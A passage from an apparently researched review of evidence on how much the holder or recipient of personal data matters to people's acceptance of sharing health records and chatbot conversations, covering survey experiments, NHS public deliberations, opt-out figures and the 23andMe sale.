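The holder of the data had the smallest effect on acceptance. Replacing a healthcare provider with a technology company could lower acceptance by at most 7 or 8 percentage points when the company held the data, and by at most 11 when it received the data. Telling people and letting them opt out, instead of telling them nothing, could raise acceptance by up to 34 points. Asking for consent did no better than offering an opt-out, which surprised Viberg Johansson and colleagues.

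They also predicted what share of people would accept a transfer of health data from a healthcare setting to a technology company under different conditions. If the company wanted the data for marketing, patients weren't told and nobody reviewed the transfer, 18% would accept. If it wanted to develop a product, patients could opt out and a committee reviewed the use, 77% would. Even with the purpose fixed as product development, acceptance ranged from 32% to 77% depending only on notice and review. Purpose still limited what those safeguards could achieve, since acceptance for marketing never exceeded 65%.

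More than 60% of those who began the questionnaire did not finish it or rushed through it, so the 1,967 people in the analysis may be unusually patient or interested. Viberg Johansson and colleagues considered making profit a separate feature but left it out because some combinations already implied it, as when a technology company develops a product. The penalty for a technology company therefore includes people's views of its profits.

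A Chinese experiment suggests that people's preferred data holder may depend on how sensitive the data is. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Public preferences for health data sharing governance*, asked 1,481 adults in March and April 2026 to make five choices, each between two data-sharing arrangements. The data custodian was either a public hospital or a neutral third party affiliated with the government. For general health information, such as test results and prescriptions, people were 8 percentage points more likely to choose an arrangement if the custodian was the third party rather than the hospital. For sensitive information, such as genetic data and mental health records, they were about 5 points less likely to do so. Li and colleagues suggest that patients may want a body with a direct clinical relationship and clear accountability when the stakes are higher, but they did not measure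 participants' beliefs about either.

Both custodians were public bodies, so the experiment provides no evidence about companies. It also didn't let people refuse both arrangements, so it can't show how many would rather not share at all.

Oddly, using the data to diagnose and treat the individual was 10 points less popular than medical research, although polls generally find people most willing to share with their own doctor. The sizes of the effects also look unreliable. If data type had varied independently of the other features, the overall effect of any feature would lie between its effects for sensitive and for general data. For diagnosis and treatment those effects were −33 and −10.5 points, but the overall effect was −10.3, weaker than both. The features may have become correlated because Li and colleagues used only 15 pairs and did not require them to be balanced. Also, three-quarters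 of the respondents were between 19 and 35, and nine in ten had a degree. This reversal of the usual preference is plausible, but the experiment needs repeating.

### When the recipient makes no difference

Tran and colleagues' experiment on ChatGPT conversations detected no effect of the recipient or the purpose on ratings of appropriateness. The 9,000 ratings averaged 37.6 out of 100. Average ratings for the six other recipients were all within 1.3 points of the average for a hospital, and those for the seven other purposes were all within 1.5 points of the average for improving the user's experience with AI. An insurer was rated no worse than a hospital, and personalised advertising no worse than studying the risks of AI. Consent had the largest effect. Ratings were 4.15 points lower when users had not been informed about the collection than when they had been asked for consent in advance,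 but informing users without asking them was rated about as highly as asking. Leaving identifying details in lowered ratings by 2 points, and failing to anonymise the conversations lowered them by 1.4.

The published results contain an error that bears on the main finding. In the analysis of appropriateness, the table gives the same four figures for "big tech company", compared with a hospital, as for "China", compared with the United States: an estimate of 1.28, a standard error of 1.07, a t-value of 1.20 and a p-value of 0.23. Two separate comparisons are very unlikely to match exactly, so someone probably copied one row over the other.

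The mistake is more likely in the China row. The ratings were split between seven recipients but only three locations, so each location had more than twice as many ratings as each recipient, and its estimate should be more precise. The standard error for China should be about 0.7, as it is in the parallel analysis of how concerned people were. A value of 1.07 is in line with the standard errors for recipients. The parallel analysis has no such duplication and also shows no effect of the recipient, so the finding probably holds despite the error.

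Alzughbi, Park and Knijnenburg (2026), in *Understanding People's Willingness to Participate in Human-LLM Conversational Interaction Research Studies*, reached a similar result at Clemson University. They gave 157 Americans 12 scenarios each and asked whether they would join a study that involved talking to a chatbot. The chatbot was either OpenAI's ChatGPT or "ScienGPT", a model from the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency that funds research. People agreed to 61% of the studies, and whether OpenAI or the NSF ran the chatbot had no overall effect (p = 0.86). Anonymisation had by far the strongest effect. People were more willing to take part when the researchers would use their data to personalise the model's answers than when nobody would train on it.

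One exception was a study about medical advice in which nobody would train on the data. If OpenAI ran the chatbot, people were less willing to join and rated the study as less safe and less appropriate. Alzughbi and colleagues suggest that people associate the NSF with research in the public interest. But they tested many combinations, and some would differ by chance. The results for film recommendations were mixed, with people preferring the NSF if the data would be kept for two months and OpenAI if it would be kept indefinitely.

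This experiment does not cleanly test the effect of the holder either. Every scenario invited people to join a research study, so they may have thought that the researchers held the data and OpenAI supplied a tool. Nine in ten had already used ChatGPT, and 84% did not know of any distinction between corporate and independent models.

### Who stores the data in a fairness audit

The holder mattered more in an experiment about auditing hiring software. To find out whether such software discriminates, an auditor needs information such as applicants' ethnicity, which applicants may not want to disclose. One solution is to split each answer into two masked parts, one for the hiring company and one for a trusted third party, so that neither can read it alone. *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (He, Jahangirirad and colleagues, 2026) asked European job seekers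 to choose between versions of this arrangement, and analysed the answers of 795.

Payment, which ranged from nothing to a $5 gift card, had the largest weight at 23.6%, followed by who would store the data at 20.3% and the fairness goal of the audit at 19.2%. Who ran the audit had a weight of 6%, and whether the data would be used only to evaluate the software or also to develop it had a weight of 5%. The holder and the purpose therefore had about equal weight, though each was split across two factors.

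When He and colleagues asked people to rank the features directly, payment fell to 7.8%, and privacy protection came first at 19.1%. People either misjudge what influences their choices or prefer not to admit that money does. The job seekers also rated each option separately. Storing the data at research centres scored 76.9% for acceptability, compared with 56.7% for commercial companies. Using the data to develop the software as well as evaluate it raised acceptability from 72% to 78.5%, perhaps because people thought their data would then do more good.

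The 20.3% is not strictly comparable with the 17.3% weight for the user in Grande and colleagues' study, because He and colleagues calculated weights for each person and then averaged them, while Grande and colleagues calculated weights from the whole sample's average preferences. Suppose half of a sample favours government storage and the other half opposes it equally strongly. The average preference is zero, so government storage seems not to matter, but individual weights would show that everyone cares about it.

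### Why the experiments disagree

Side by side, the six experiments give the holder or recipient anything from a fifth of the weight to none:

| Experiment | Holder or recipient | Purpose | Feature with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grande and colleagues | 17% (recipient) | 12% | Kind of information (59%) |
| Viberg Johansson and colleagues | 8% (holder), 12% (recipient) | 19% | What people are told (39%) |
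| Li and colleagues | 8% (holder) | 15% | Sensitivity of the data (44%) |
| He and colleagues | 20% (storage), 6% (who runs the audit) | 19% (goal), 5% (use) | Payment (24%) |
| Tran and colleagues | Not detectable | Not detectable | Not being informed |
| Alzughbi and colleagues | Not detectable overall | Small; personalisation raised willingness | Anonymisation |

(The Chinese weights come from the same calculation as before, applied to the published effects.)

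A shortage of ratings cannot explain the ChatGPT result. The American penalty for a technology company was 0.23 on a scale four points wide, or about 6 points out of 100. Tran and colleagues had enough ratings to detect a difference of about 3 points, so if their participants had minded technology companies as much as Grande and colleagues' did, the analysis would almost certainly have shown it.

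Tran and colleagues suggest that people object to the sharing whoever receives the data. The average rating was low, and general attitudes sometimes outweigh the details of a scenario. In *The Impact of Transparency in AI Systems on Users' Data-Sharing Intentions*, Rosenberger, Kuhlemann and colleagues (2025) found that 240 people were as willing to share data with an opaque AI system as with a transparent one, while those who trusted AI in general were more willing. But people with low trust usually still distinguish between recipients. In Grande and colleagues' experiment, the least willing of the three groups gave ratings close to the bottom of the scale, yet still rated a technology company 0.20 lower. Tran and colleagues' average of 37.6 out of 100 also leaves plenty of room for a disliked recipient to score lower.

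Inattention is a more serious possibility. In a pilot, Tran and colleagues made participants spend at least five seconds on each vignette, but the researchers dropped the requirement because the survey took noticeably longer and participants liked it less. Evidently some people had been spending less than five seconds on a paragraph with seven varying details. Participants may also have stopped taking the stories seriously, because combining details at random produces some strange ones. *PrivacySIM* (2026), a test of whether language models can simulate people's privacy choices, includes scenarios in the same wording, including one in which a university computer scientist receives ChatGPT conversations in order to personalise advertising. Skimming shrinks every effect towards zero, which would explain why even leaving people uninformed produced a drop of only 4 points.

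It does not explain the Clemson result, though. Alzughbi and colleagues removed people who rushed or failed attention checks, and found that anonymisation had very strong effects, so their participants were clearly reading.

Both experiments that found no effect of the recipient used people who are comfortable with chatbots. Tran and colleagues' participants all used ChatGPT, and their average age was 36. People who strongly object to a technology company having their data are less likely to be in such a sample. British polls also find a much narrower gap between the NHS and private providers among young people. But the job seekers in the fairness experiment were mostly young and came from the same recruitment website as the Clemson participants, and their answers for research centres and companies differed by 20 points. The sample therefore probably explains only part of why the two experiments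 found no effect.

ChatGPT users may also think that because a company already has their conversations, sharing them with a hospital or a university would add little exposure. This fits contextual integrity fairly well, because the sender may already have set people's expectations. It works less well for Alzughbi and colleagues' scenarios, in which the conversations had not happened yet. There, which organisations the study compared may matter more. The NSF is a government agency, and Americans who distrust OpenAI may not trust the government any better. A hospital might have been more acceptable than OpenAI even though the NSF was not. A narrow choice of organisations can't explain Tran and colleagues' result, because their seven recipients included a hospital, an insurer, a government agency and a charity.

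How prominently the question presents the organisation may explain some of the remaining difference between the studies. He and colleagues found a 20-point gap by asking people to rate each type of organisation in turn, much as a pollster does. Grande and colleagues found a gap of about 6 points in 100 in scenarios where the organisation was one of four features, and Tran and colleagues found none in vignettes where it was one of seven in a block of text. Storage still had a 20% weight in the fairness experiment's choice tasks, which also had seven features, but people there were comparing two designs side by side. The comparison between studies is rough because the scales and the data differ, and none of the six experiments tested whether presentation affects how much the organisation counts. If this explanation is right, people's reactions should be closer to the polls when a newspaper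 headline names a company and little else, and closer to the vignettes when a consent form names the company halfway down.

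## Do people judge the holder differently after learning more?

The people in the polls and experiments answered within minutes, and most knew little about how organisations use data. Since 2015, British health and research bodies have run several public deliberations, in which people learn about the subject before giving their views. Participants have mostly become more willing to let outside organisations, including companies, use NHS records. They still prefer universities and charities, but usually come to treat the type of organisation as one condition among several. It is much less certain that the same would happen among people who have not taken part, or with data that the NHS does not hold.

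### Purpose first, then the organisation

The Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, commissioned Ipsos MORI's *The One-Way Mirror* (2016) to find out whether people object to all commercial use of health data or only to some of it. In the study's survey, 54% of people supported companies using health data for research. Before the survey, 246 people took part in 16 workshops in September and October 2015. Half of the workshops were full-day events for the general public, and the others were for doctors, patients with long-term conditions or members of a long-running health study. Participants discussed examples such as an analytics company studying patients' journeys through an NHS trust, and insurers using hospital data to set premiums.

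Ipsos MORI summarised the discussions as four tests. It concluded that participants always applied the tests in the same order and rejected a proposal as soon as it failed one.

| Test | Usually accepted | Depended on the case | Usually refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why is the organisation using the data? | Clear public benefit | Mixed public and private benefit | Purely private benefit |
| Who is using it? | Public health bodies | Companies in the health sector | Companies that do nothing for public health |
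| What data is it? | Anonymous totals | Data from which someone might piece together a person's identity | Details that identify people and could harm them |
| How does the organisation keep it safe? | Secure storage, which most people took for granted | – | Insecure storage |

On this account, people consider what the data will be used for before they consider who will use it. Once participants accepted the purpose, they often worried less about a company being commercial. They still preferred analytics firms working closely with the NHS, followed by drug companies and then by shops and pharmacies. Nearly everyone wanted to exclude insurers.

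The order is probably less strict than Ipsos MORI suggests. Participants also used the type of organisation to guess its purpose, so one that they did not trust to serve the public had in effect already failed the first test. Some people did not follow the order at all. Explicit patient consent alone could win over a group that Ipsos MORI called Pragmatic Sceptics, who doubted that profit and public benefit could go together. The four tests also did not come purely from the discussions, because the Wellcome Trust had suggested the factors when it commissioned the work.

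The survey that followed, of 2,017 adults, included a cleaner test. Interviewers described an organisation using de-identified records to check an approved drug for side effects, and told half the sample that it was a public health regulator and the other half that it was a drug company. On a five-point scale of acceptability, the regulator averaged 3.65 and the company 3.55, a difference that was not statistically significant. The wording may have raised the company's score, since only its half of the sample was told that the company would cover the costs. Grande and colleagues' American respondents marked a drug company down by 0.19 on a scale of the same width.

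The average gap was small, but it was larger among people who had earlier opposed commercial access. They gave the regulator 3.20 and the drug company 2.94, while supporters rated the two almost equally. Other uses had much less support across the whole sample. Only 26% supported insurers using anonymised records to set their prices, and 37% supported companies using them to market health products (the example given was a low-fat margarine). These questions, like most polls, varied both the company and the purpose.

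### A summit and several juries

OneLondon, a partnership of the NHS, local councils and the Greater London Authority, brought 100 Londoners together for four days over two weekends in February and March 2020. Recruiters chose people with positive, neutral and cautious attitudes to data sharing. OneLondon's report, *Public deliberation in the use of health and care data*, describes how participants became more supportive of uses beyond individual care as they learned about them, though they consistently wanted policy to respect people who refused.

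For research, participants mainly set terms for companies' access to the data, and insurers were the only type of organisation they excluded. They wanted the NHS to receive a share of the benefits, such as profits, intellectual property or discounts on new drugs, and to publish a yearly account in plain English of who had used the data and why. They also wanted it to charge users according to their turnover and potential profit, so a drug company could use the data but would pay more than a university.

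Citizens' juries, which are smaller groups that hear witnesses and answer set questions, have produced similar results. The University of Manchester's *Citizens jury says share my data* describes one set, Health Data on Trial, in which jurors voted anonymously before, during and after the process. Many sceptics moved towards supporting data sharing with proper controls when the public would benefit. Anonymity matters because people in a friendly group may say what they think the organisers want to hear.

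In November 2016 another 36 people, in Manchester and York, spent four days judging the plans of Connected Health Cities, a health data programme in the north of England. Connected Health Cities reports that most of them supported its plans. The doubters were worried about the NHS itself. Even with a trusted holder, they suspected that using data to improve efficiency might lead to closed services or unfair distribution of care.

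In 2021, three juries each spent 36 hours over eight days considering the data sharing that the government had introduced during the Covid-19 pandemic. *Data Sharing in a Pandemic*, by NIHR ARC-GM, a publicly funded research centre in Greater Manchester, reports that the juries thought the government had been right to use emergency powers but should have been more open. Laverty and colleagues (2024) write in *The power and promise of transparency* that these powers let government health bodies work with large technology and analytics companies, with little consultation beforehand and little explanation of what the partnerships meant for the security of health data.

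### NHS England's programme, 2024 to 2026

The largest exercise began in early 2024, when NHS England, the body that runs the health service in England, and the Department of Health and Social Care commissioned the research agency Thinks Insight & Strategy to hold a series of deliberations. According to NHS England's *National engagement on data* (2025), about 100 people deliberated for 15 to 18 hours in each round. Researchers also held interviews or small group meetings with 70 to 90 people from groups that consultations tend to miss, such as carers, transgender people and domestic abuse survivors. They then ran an online survey to find out what people thought without deliberating, except in the last round, when the survey came first.

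**The value of data.** The first round, in May 2024, involved 101 deliberators, 88 people from seldom-heard groups and a survey of 4,000. In one exercise, facilitators described a medical research charity training an AI tool on patient data to improve breast cancer diagnosis and treatment, then replaced the charity with a start-up drug company. NHS England reports that participants felt significantly less comfortable with the company. They thought it might manipulate the results to sell more products, and they doubted a start-up's security.

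A different exercise kept the type of organisation roughly constant and changed what it would produce. Trust fell when a non-profit body wanted data on Alzheimer's disease to develop a drug or device instead of writing a research paper, because a drug or device could make a profit. Part of the gap between the charity and the company in the AI example may therefore have been a reaction to profit, which people usually associate with companies but can also object to in a charity.

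Both exercises took place on the first day, before participants had learned how the NHS decides who gets access. On the second day, specialists explained what it costs to look after the data and how access works. Researchers must apply to use a secure data environment, a controlled computer system where they can analyse data without taking it away, and a data access committee judges each application. Participants came to support charging researchers, and most were happy for the NHS to make a surplus if all of it went back into the NHS and the government did not cut funding in response. They did not see this as selling their data.

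The survey respondents were more doubtful. Although 62% were comfortable with the NHS charging for access, 30% thought it wrong for the NHS to make money this way, and 44% disagreed. Support was 58% for a small surplus and 38% for a large one. Adding one sentence to the question, saying that the NHS would keep the money, raised support by 6 points for the small surplus and 10 for the large one, though many people remained opposed.

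The deliberators also changed their minds about their own data. At the start, 33% said they were very unlikely to opt out of the NHS sharing it, and at the end 73% did. Ninety-seven people answered the first time and 83 the second, so some of the change could have come from sceptics leaving. But even if none of the 14 missing people would have said they were very unlikely to opt out, the share would have risen to about 63%. The number very likely to opt out also rose, from four people to eight.

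**GP records.** Each GP practice in England is the controller of its patients' records and decides whether to share them for research or planning. NHS England reports that the 98 people who completed the 15-hour round on GP data overwhelmingly wanted to move this decision to national or regional bodies. They wanted this even though GP practices had the highest rating for trust with health data in the British polls. They thought the current arrangement took GPs away from patients, exposed them to blame for other people's mistakes and led to inconsistent decisions. They wanted the new bodies to include GPs, lay people and security experts, and to have some independence from politicians.

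Survey respondents, who had only a few minutes to consider the question, were more reluctant to change. Informed participants evidently saw whether they trusted a holder and who should decide as separate questions. People new to the idea may see only that their doctor is losing control of the data.

In the round on opt-outs, 106 people completed 18 hours of discussion over five sessions. NHS England reports that 77% of them would remove the right to opt out when the NHS uses data to plan and improve services. They saw this as part of a social contract with a health service that is free to use. For research, they wanted to keep the opt-out, partly because private companies might profit from the data, and some wanted the right to refuse even though they did not expect to use it. They were more relaxed about research the NHS would do itself, so the recipient affected whether people thought they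 should have a choice. About a quarter, though, saw a strong argument for allowing no opt-outs.

The most recent round considered linking health records to other data, such as that held by government departments. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 115 people completed 18 hours of deliberation. NHS England's *Cohort 4 report* lists their recommendations, which include letting all types of user apply for access. Many participants were uncomfortable with private companies, but most concluded that companies could have access if the public benefited enough. The participants also recommended that an independent national body examine every request, publish its decisions and be able to overrule government departments, and that organisations that misuse the data face consequences, such as fines or the loss of access.

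Participants disagreed about whether officials should use health data to catch people claiming support they were not entitled to or to control immigration. Some would never allow these uses, some accepted them all, and others accepted them only with extensive safeguards. These uses divided participants more than private research did, even though the public bodies involved would have no profit motive.

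Participants still considered the type of organisation. They were more cautious the more remote a project's benefit was, particularly if they also had doubts about the institution or the kind of data. They also recommended that a new opt-out system consider letting people choose by type of user, as well as by purpose and type of data. Every kind of organisation could then apply for data, but a person might still refuse some of them.

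### Who stayed opposed

In Ipsos MORI's survey, 17% would not want commercial organisations to have health data for research under any circumstances. A fifth of these people thought that companies could not store it safely, and about as many thought that nobody should profit from health data, whatever the benefits. Asked to choose, 25% of all respondents would rather lose the research than allow commercial access. In the workshops, the firmest opponents worried more about society than about themselves. They feared that companies would undermine the NHS, so a personal opt-out did not reassure them.

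Learning more also made a few participants in NHS England's first round less trusting, in some cases because the detail confused them and raised new doubts. One woman in north London was content for universities to have her data but objected to drug companies making large profits that did not benefit the NHS. Others remained uneasy about the outside supplier of the Federated Data Platform, the software that connects data across the NHS. Participants were also surprised to learn that GPs are contractors to the NHS, which cast doubt on their assumption that GPs shared its good intentions.

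Domestic abuse survivors, homeless people and people with past involvement in the justice system often mistrusted the NHS because public institutions had treated them badly. Transgender people and sex workers recalled research that had informed policies discriminating against them. The NHS's public status, which reassures most people, was part of what worried these groups. In the round on opt-outs, many of them considered a choice essential however secure the data was.

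### Would the wider public change its mind too?

The health service had an interest in the results. NHS England's stated aims for its programme included building public trust as well as finding out what people thought, and participants learned a great deal from its own specialists. The results still have some value. Privacy groups also presented in the round on opt-outs, and most participants still voted to remove the opt-out for planning. The Wellcome Trust, which is independent of the NHS but also supports medical research, had obtained broadly similar results almost ten years earlier.

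Organisers can also influence the outcome through the questions they allow. Hopkins Van Mil's *What do people think about 'fair' uses of data held by the NHS?* describes juries held in London, Leeds and Taunton in 2019, where 60 people considered what makes a partnership between the NHS and an outside organisation fair. Connected by Data's *Foundations of Fairness* records that facilitators told jurors to debate only how such partnerships should work, not whether they should exist. The juries therefore can't show that informed people accept the partnerships.

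NHS England's first round did not cover charging different types of user different prices, because officials were unsure whether Treasury rules allowed it. OneLondon's participants could discuss such prices, and they recommended them. Leaving the subject out of NHS England's round removed one of the main ways its participants could have treated companies differently, so the results probably understate how much the type of organisation mattered to them.

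Taking part may have persuaded people as much as the information did. When NHS England's participants explained why their trust had grown, they most often cited the experience itself. They saw the invitation as a sign that the health service was listening, and they were impressed by how seriously the others took the subject. Most had also answered a letter and agreed to give up three days, which many people would not do, though organisers recruited some cautious and disengaged people to compensate.

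The wider public will have none of these experiences. In the survey for the same round, respondents answered a question about trust before and after reading some information, and the share who trusted the NHS to make balanced decisions about access to their data rose only from 60% to 65%. Understanding Patient Data found in the survey that accompanied the 2019 juries that 63% of people did not know that the NHS gives outside organisations access to data, and many of them may first learn about it from a newspaper story.

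The deliberators' approval also depended on arrangements, some of which did not exist. People who accepted companies in the round on linked data did so on the understanding that a powerful independent body would vet them and punish misuse. NHS England warns against treating the results of its first round as "blanket permission". An organisation that cites the recommendation that any type of user may apply, but does not meet the conditions attached to it, does not have the participants' agreement.

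The deliberations mostly varied who received the data, while the NHS continued to hold it. Participants in the first round were reassured that the NHS would keep control, and they wanted it to own the data on the Federated Data Platform even though a company supplied the software. They came to accept companies as supervised users of NHS records, which is very different from accepting a company that holds the data and sets the rules. None of the deliberations asked people to compare the NHS with such a company.

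## Do people act on what they say?

Polls, experiments and deliberations record what people say, but people often seem more permissive in what they do. medConfidential (2026), a British group that campaigns for medical confidentiality, reports that when pollsters describe the current rules on NHS data neutrally, close to half of people say they would opt out. Only 5% to 6% of patients in England have opted out. If behaviour shows what people really want, the polls on data holders are much weaker evidence than they seem. But people may also have a real preference and fail to act on it, and the two explanations are hard to tell apart.

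### The privacy paradox

People who say they worry about privacy still hand over their personal details, a pattern researchers call the privacy paradox. One explanation is that people weigh the benefit against the risk and decide the benefit is worth it, in which case there is no paradox. Wildemann and Ambach (2026), in *Trust by Context, Not by Design?*, review several reasons to doubt that people weigh the two carefully. The reward is immediate, while the harm is distant and uncertain, so people discount it. Companies preselect the options that suit them. Hardly anyone reads the terms, and McDonald and Cranor estimated in 2008 that reading every privacy policy a person encounters in a year would take about 76 working days. Consent screens also tend to offer everything or nothing, so someone who wants the service without the reuse of their data can't choose that.

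People also ask for large sums to reveal sensitive facts but won't pay small sums to protect the same facts. *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) suggests a reason other than indifference: customers can't tell which companies protect their data, so paying extra might buy nothing.

Erlei and colleagues gave 610 people a shopping task and the option of an AI assistant that used their personal data. The assistant raised their earnings, but the data might leak to a pricing algorithm, which would offer them a worse deal. A comparison group risked losing the same amount in a random lottery. When participants knew that the chance of a loss was 30%, about half used the assistant, whether the loss would come from a leak or from the lottery. When they knew only that the chance was between 10% and 50%, the threat of a leak put off more people than the lottery did. On average,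 participants also bid more for a label revealing whether a future system was safe than the label could be expected to save them. This doesn't look like indifference to privacy, and people who read a vague privacy notice usually don't know the exact risk either. The evidence is mixed, though, as Erlei and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people put a lower value on their data when they were unsure who would receive it.

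### Donating conversations to a Swiss model

Wildemann and Ambach studied people's decisions about donating data rather than their opinions. In early 2026 they invited Swiss residents to question a chatbot about upcoming ballots. The chatbot ran on Apertus, an open model from the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL. After at least two exchanges, participants chose whether to donate their anonymised conversations to train an open-source model. Of the 205 people in the analysis, 188 (91.7%) agreed. They believed the donation was real, but the researchers stored no conversations and told them so afterwards.

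Some participants first saw a label, modelled on food labels, that showed where the model came from and how it protected privacy. Others had a control panel for setting what they shared, for which purposes, where and for how long. A third group had both and a fourth had neither. Donation rates ranged from 90.0% with neither to 93.3% with the panel alone, a gap that chance could easily produce. Because nine in ten people were already willing to donate, the label and panel had little room to raise the rate. The label also didn't make people feel better informed, so the experiment was a weak test of transparency.

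The settings people chose on the panel are more informative than the donation rate. Of the 102 people who had a panel, 67.6% allowed academic research only, 59.8% wanted the data deleted once the research had served its purpose, and 47.1% required Swiss servers. People without a panel donated about as often but could not set limits. Many of them probably wanted the same limits, which a developer who only counted donations would have missed.

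Every participant dealt with the same non-commercial project, so the experiment can't show whether a company would have received fewer donations. The donation rate is similar to the 91.2% of Germans who told Dotter and colleagues that they would give German universities access to their health data, which suggests that people can act as they say they would when they trust the holder. However, the sample was favourable because about half of the participants came through LinkedIn, university networks and personal contacts, although those from a commercial panel donated just as readily (92.9%). Another 86 people started the study but did not finish it or failed an attention check. If all of them had refused to donate, the rate would have been 65%.

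### Opting out of NHS data use

Patients in England can use the national data opt-out to stop the NHS from using their confidential records for research and planning, with some exceptions. NHS England's *National Data Opt-Out* reports 3,619,104 opt-outs in November 2024, or 5.40% of people registered with a GP. That percentage would require 67 million registered patients, but GP practices have only about 62 million. Opt-outs stay on record after death, so the total probably includes people who have died. NHS England's *National Data Opt-Out Open Data* excludes them, and medConfidential uses it to report 3.464 million opt-outs, or 5.6%, for March 2025.

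Perhaps half of these opt-outs date from 2021, when the NHS planned to collect GP records centrally for planning and research. Stanciuc (2026), in *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt*, reports a letter in which James Frith, the minister for health innovation, says the plan pushed the opt-out rate from below 1% to above 5%. His starting figure is almost certainly too low, because official statistics recorded 1.6 million opt-outs in July 2018, about 2.8% of England's population. medConfidential puts the starting rate at 2.2%, but it gives the same figure for 2016, so this may be out of date. Even if the rate started at 2.8%, the rise means that more than a million people opted out.

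In 2020 the NHS collected GP data centrally for use only in the pandemic, and opt-outs fell slightly. In 2021 it planned to collect similar data without that limit, and opt-outs roughly doubled. The NHS was to hold the data both times, so the wider purpose explains the rise better than who would hold it. However, the emergency may have made people more tolerant in 2020, and the later plan attracted far more criticism.

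Even people who acted often chose the wrong opt-out. To stop a GP practice from passing on records for research and planning, patients need a "type 1" opt-out, which is separate from the national one. The share of patients with a type 1 opt-out rose by only about a quarter, from 2.59% to 3.3%, which medConfidential attributes to the NHS publicising only the national opt-out. Other people wrongly believe they have opted out. About 20% of people say in polls that they have, so roughly seven in ten of them must be mistaken. Understanding Patient Data reports that 41% of those who are comfortable with the use of their own data have opted out, and takes this as a sign of informed caution, but many of these people have probably never opted out.

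In the dispute over Palantir, what people said can be compared directly with what they did. In Understanding Patient Data's survey of May 2026, about 14% of all respondents said that stories about the company made them more likely to opt out or stay opted out. According to Frith's letter, about 60,000 people, or 0.1% of the population, opted out in the four months to August. Some of the 14% had already opted out, but the share who said they were more likely to opt out was still clearly many times the share who did.

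The national data opt-out also does not currently apply to products on the Federated Data Platform, for which Palantir supplies the software, according to a written answer from the UK Parliament. A patient who opts out in protest may therefore withdraw from medical research unconnected with Palantir while her records stay on the platform. *Palantir NHS data platform* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 44,000 people filed legal objections to the platform itself.

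### When the holder was for sale

The American genetic-testing company 23andMe is a rare case in which the holder of the data changed but the declared use did not. Customers mailed in a saliva sample and received a report on their ancestry and health risks. The company asked them separately whether researchers could use their de-identified data, and more than 80% agreed, according to its executives' testimony in the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Securing Americans' Genetic Information* (2025). This is far above what polls would predict for a commercial holder, but people who object to giving a company their DNA don't become its customers.

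23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025 and looked for a buyer. The Record's *23andMe leadership grilled by lawmakers demanding answers about data security* reports that by 10 June, 1.9 million of its 15 million customers had chosen to delete their data. That is about one in eight in less than three months, more than twice the share of patients who have ever used the NHS opt-out. The Record also reported that customers wrote to the privacy ombudsman in the bankruptcy case about difficulties deleting their accounts, so the number who wanted to leave was probably higher.

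Most of those who left did so before they knew who the new holder would be. Regeneron, a drug company, beat six other bidders in an auction in May with an offer of $256 million. It then lost a final round on 13 June to TTAM, a non-profit founded by 23andMe's former chief executive, Anne Wojcicki, which paid $305 million. A week later, the US Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri's *In re 23andMe Holding Co* still put the number of deletions at about 1.9 million, although the company had begun to notify customers of the sale. A week is short and the figure is rounded, but deletions evidently did not surge once the buyer was known. This fits Erlei and colleagues' finding that an unclear risk puts people off more than a known one.

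23andMe customers had other reasons to leave besides the possible change of holder. Hackers had obtained the data of about 7 million customers in 2023, and news of the bankruptcy may have reminded people that the company still had their DNA. Customers also had little to lose by leaving, because they already had the reports they had paid for. NHS patients lose nothing by opting out either, but they had not been told that the organisation holding their data was for sale. The buyer, now 23andMe Research Institute, must still let customers delete their data, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Ellison reaches multistate settlement of bankruptcy claims against 23andMe*, 2026).

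### Telling people that their choices train AI

Consent to training could also change how people behave while a company is collecting their data. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) tested this in *Opting In?* with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Some participants learned that their decisions could be used to train an AI for future players. They could read how the training would work and choose whether to allow it.

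Most people opted in, and most did not read the information. Those who opted in without reading played much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read rejected more unfair offers, perhaps to teach the AI to be fair. In a second experiment, a longer explanation did not increase reading or change behaviour any more than a short one did. People who chose to read may already have been more concerned about fairness, so reading may not explain the whole difference. But the experiment shows that people can agree to AI training without it changing how they behave, which makes it hard to believe they had thought about it.

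The most useful figure for chatbots would be the share of users who switch training off. Developers could count these users exactly but do not seem to publish the number. A published figure would still depend heavily on the default setting and on how many users knew they had a choice. Most of the Meta users in noyb's survey did not remember being told.

### Can continued use count as consent?

The 23andMe case put this question before a judge. To create an account, customers had ticked a box saying they had read the terms. They could open the terms through a link but did not have to. In every version of its privacy statement since 2007, the company had warned that it might sell personal data as part of a sale of the business. But it had also promised on other pages not to share genetic data, and in earlier versions of the statement not to sell individuals' data without explicit consent. Neil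 Richards, the law professor who served as ombudsman, studied all this and could not say with certainty whether the sale was consistent with the company's policies. Customers who had only ticked the box could hardly have known what they had agreed to.

Richards recommended that customers should have to opt in before the company transferred their data. The judge refused to require this, partly because the business, staff and privacy policy would stay the same, and partly because the requirement might have prevented the sale. Texas had argued that its law, which gives people exclusive control over their genetic data, already required the company to ask. The judge replied that a customer "does not exercise control by doing nothing". Public Citizen, an American consumer group that opposed the sale, cites a Californian law under which "express consent cannot be inferred from inaction".

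The judge's view that silence is not a refusal is compatible with California's law, which does not count silence as agreement. Where the law lets a company proceed without consent, as the judge found it did here, the company can do so when customers are silent, but it can't claim that they agreed.

Using a service for years is some evidence that people accept the training, but only if they know about it, can refuse it easily and would not lose the service by refusing. Otherwise, continued use is as hard to interpret as staying in an opt-out scheme. Leaving is better evidence because it takes effort, but it too understates how many people object. The gap between the 14% who were put off by stories about Palantir and the 0.1% who opted out may exist because people did not feel strongly, or because few got round to finding the form.

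A developer could measure this gap fairly easily. It could ask a random sample of users whether it may train on their conversations, with neither answer preselected, and compare the share who refuse with the share who had already switched the training setting off. If the two shares were close, the developer could reasonably argue that users who left the setting on did not mind.

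## Why does the holder matter to people?

A developer that measures how many of its users object to training still does not know why they object, and different reasons call for different remedies. Someone who fears what a company will do with their data next year might accept a binding limit on its use. That limit would not satisfy someone who thinks companies should not make money from patients. People may also refuse because nobody would be punished if things went wrong, because the company does not belong in the setting where they gave the data, or because organisations have treated them badly before. These explanations overlap, and few studies have tried to separate them.

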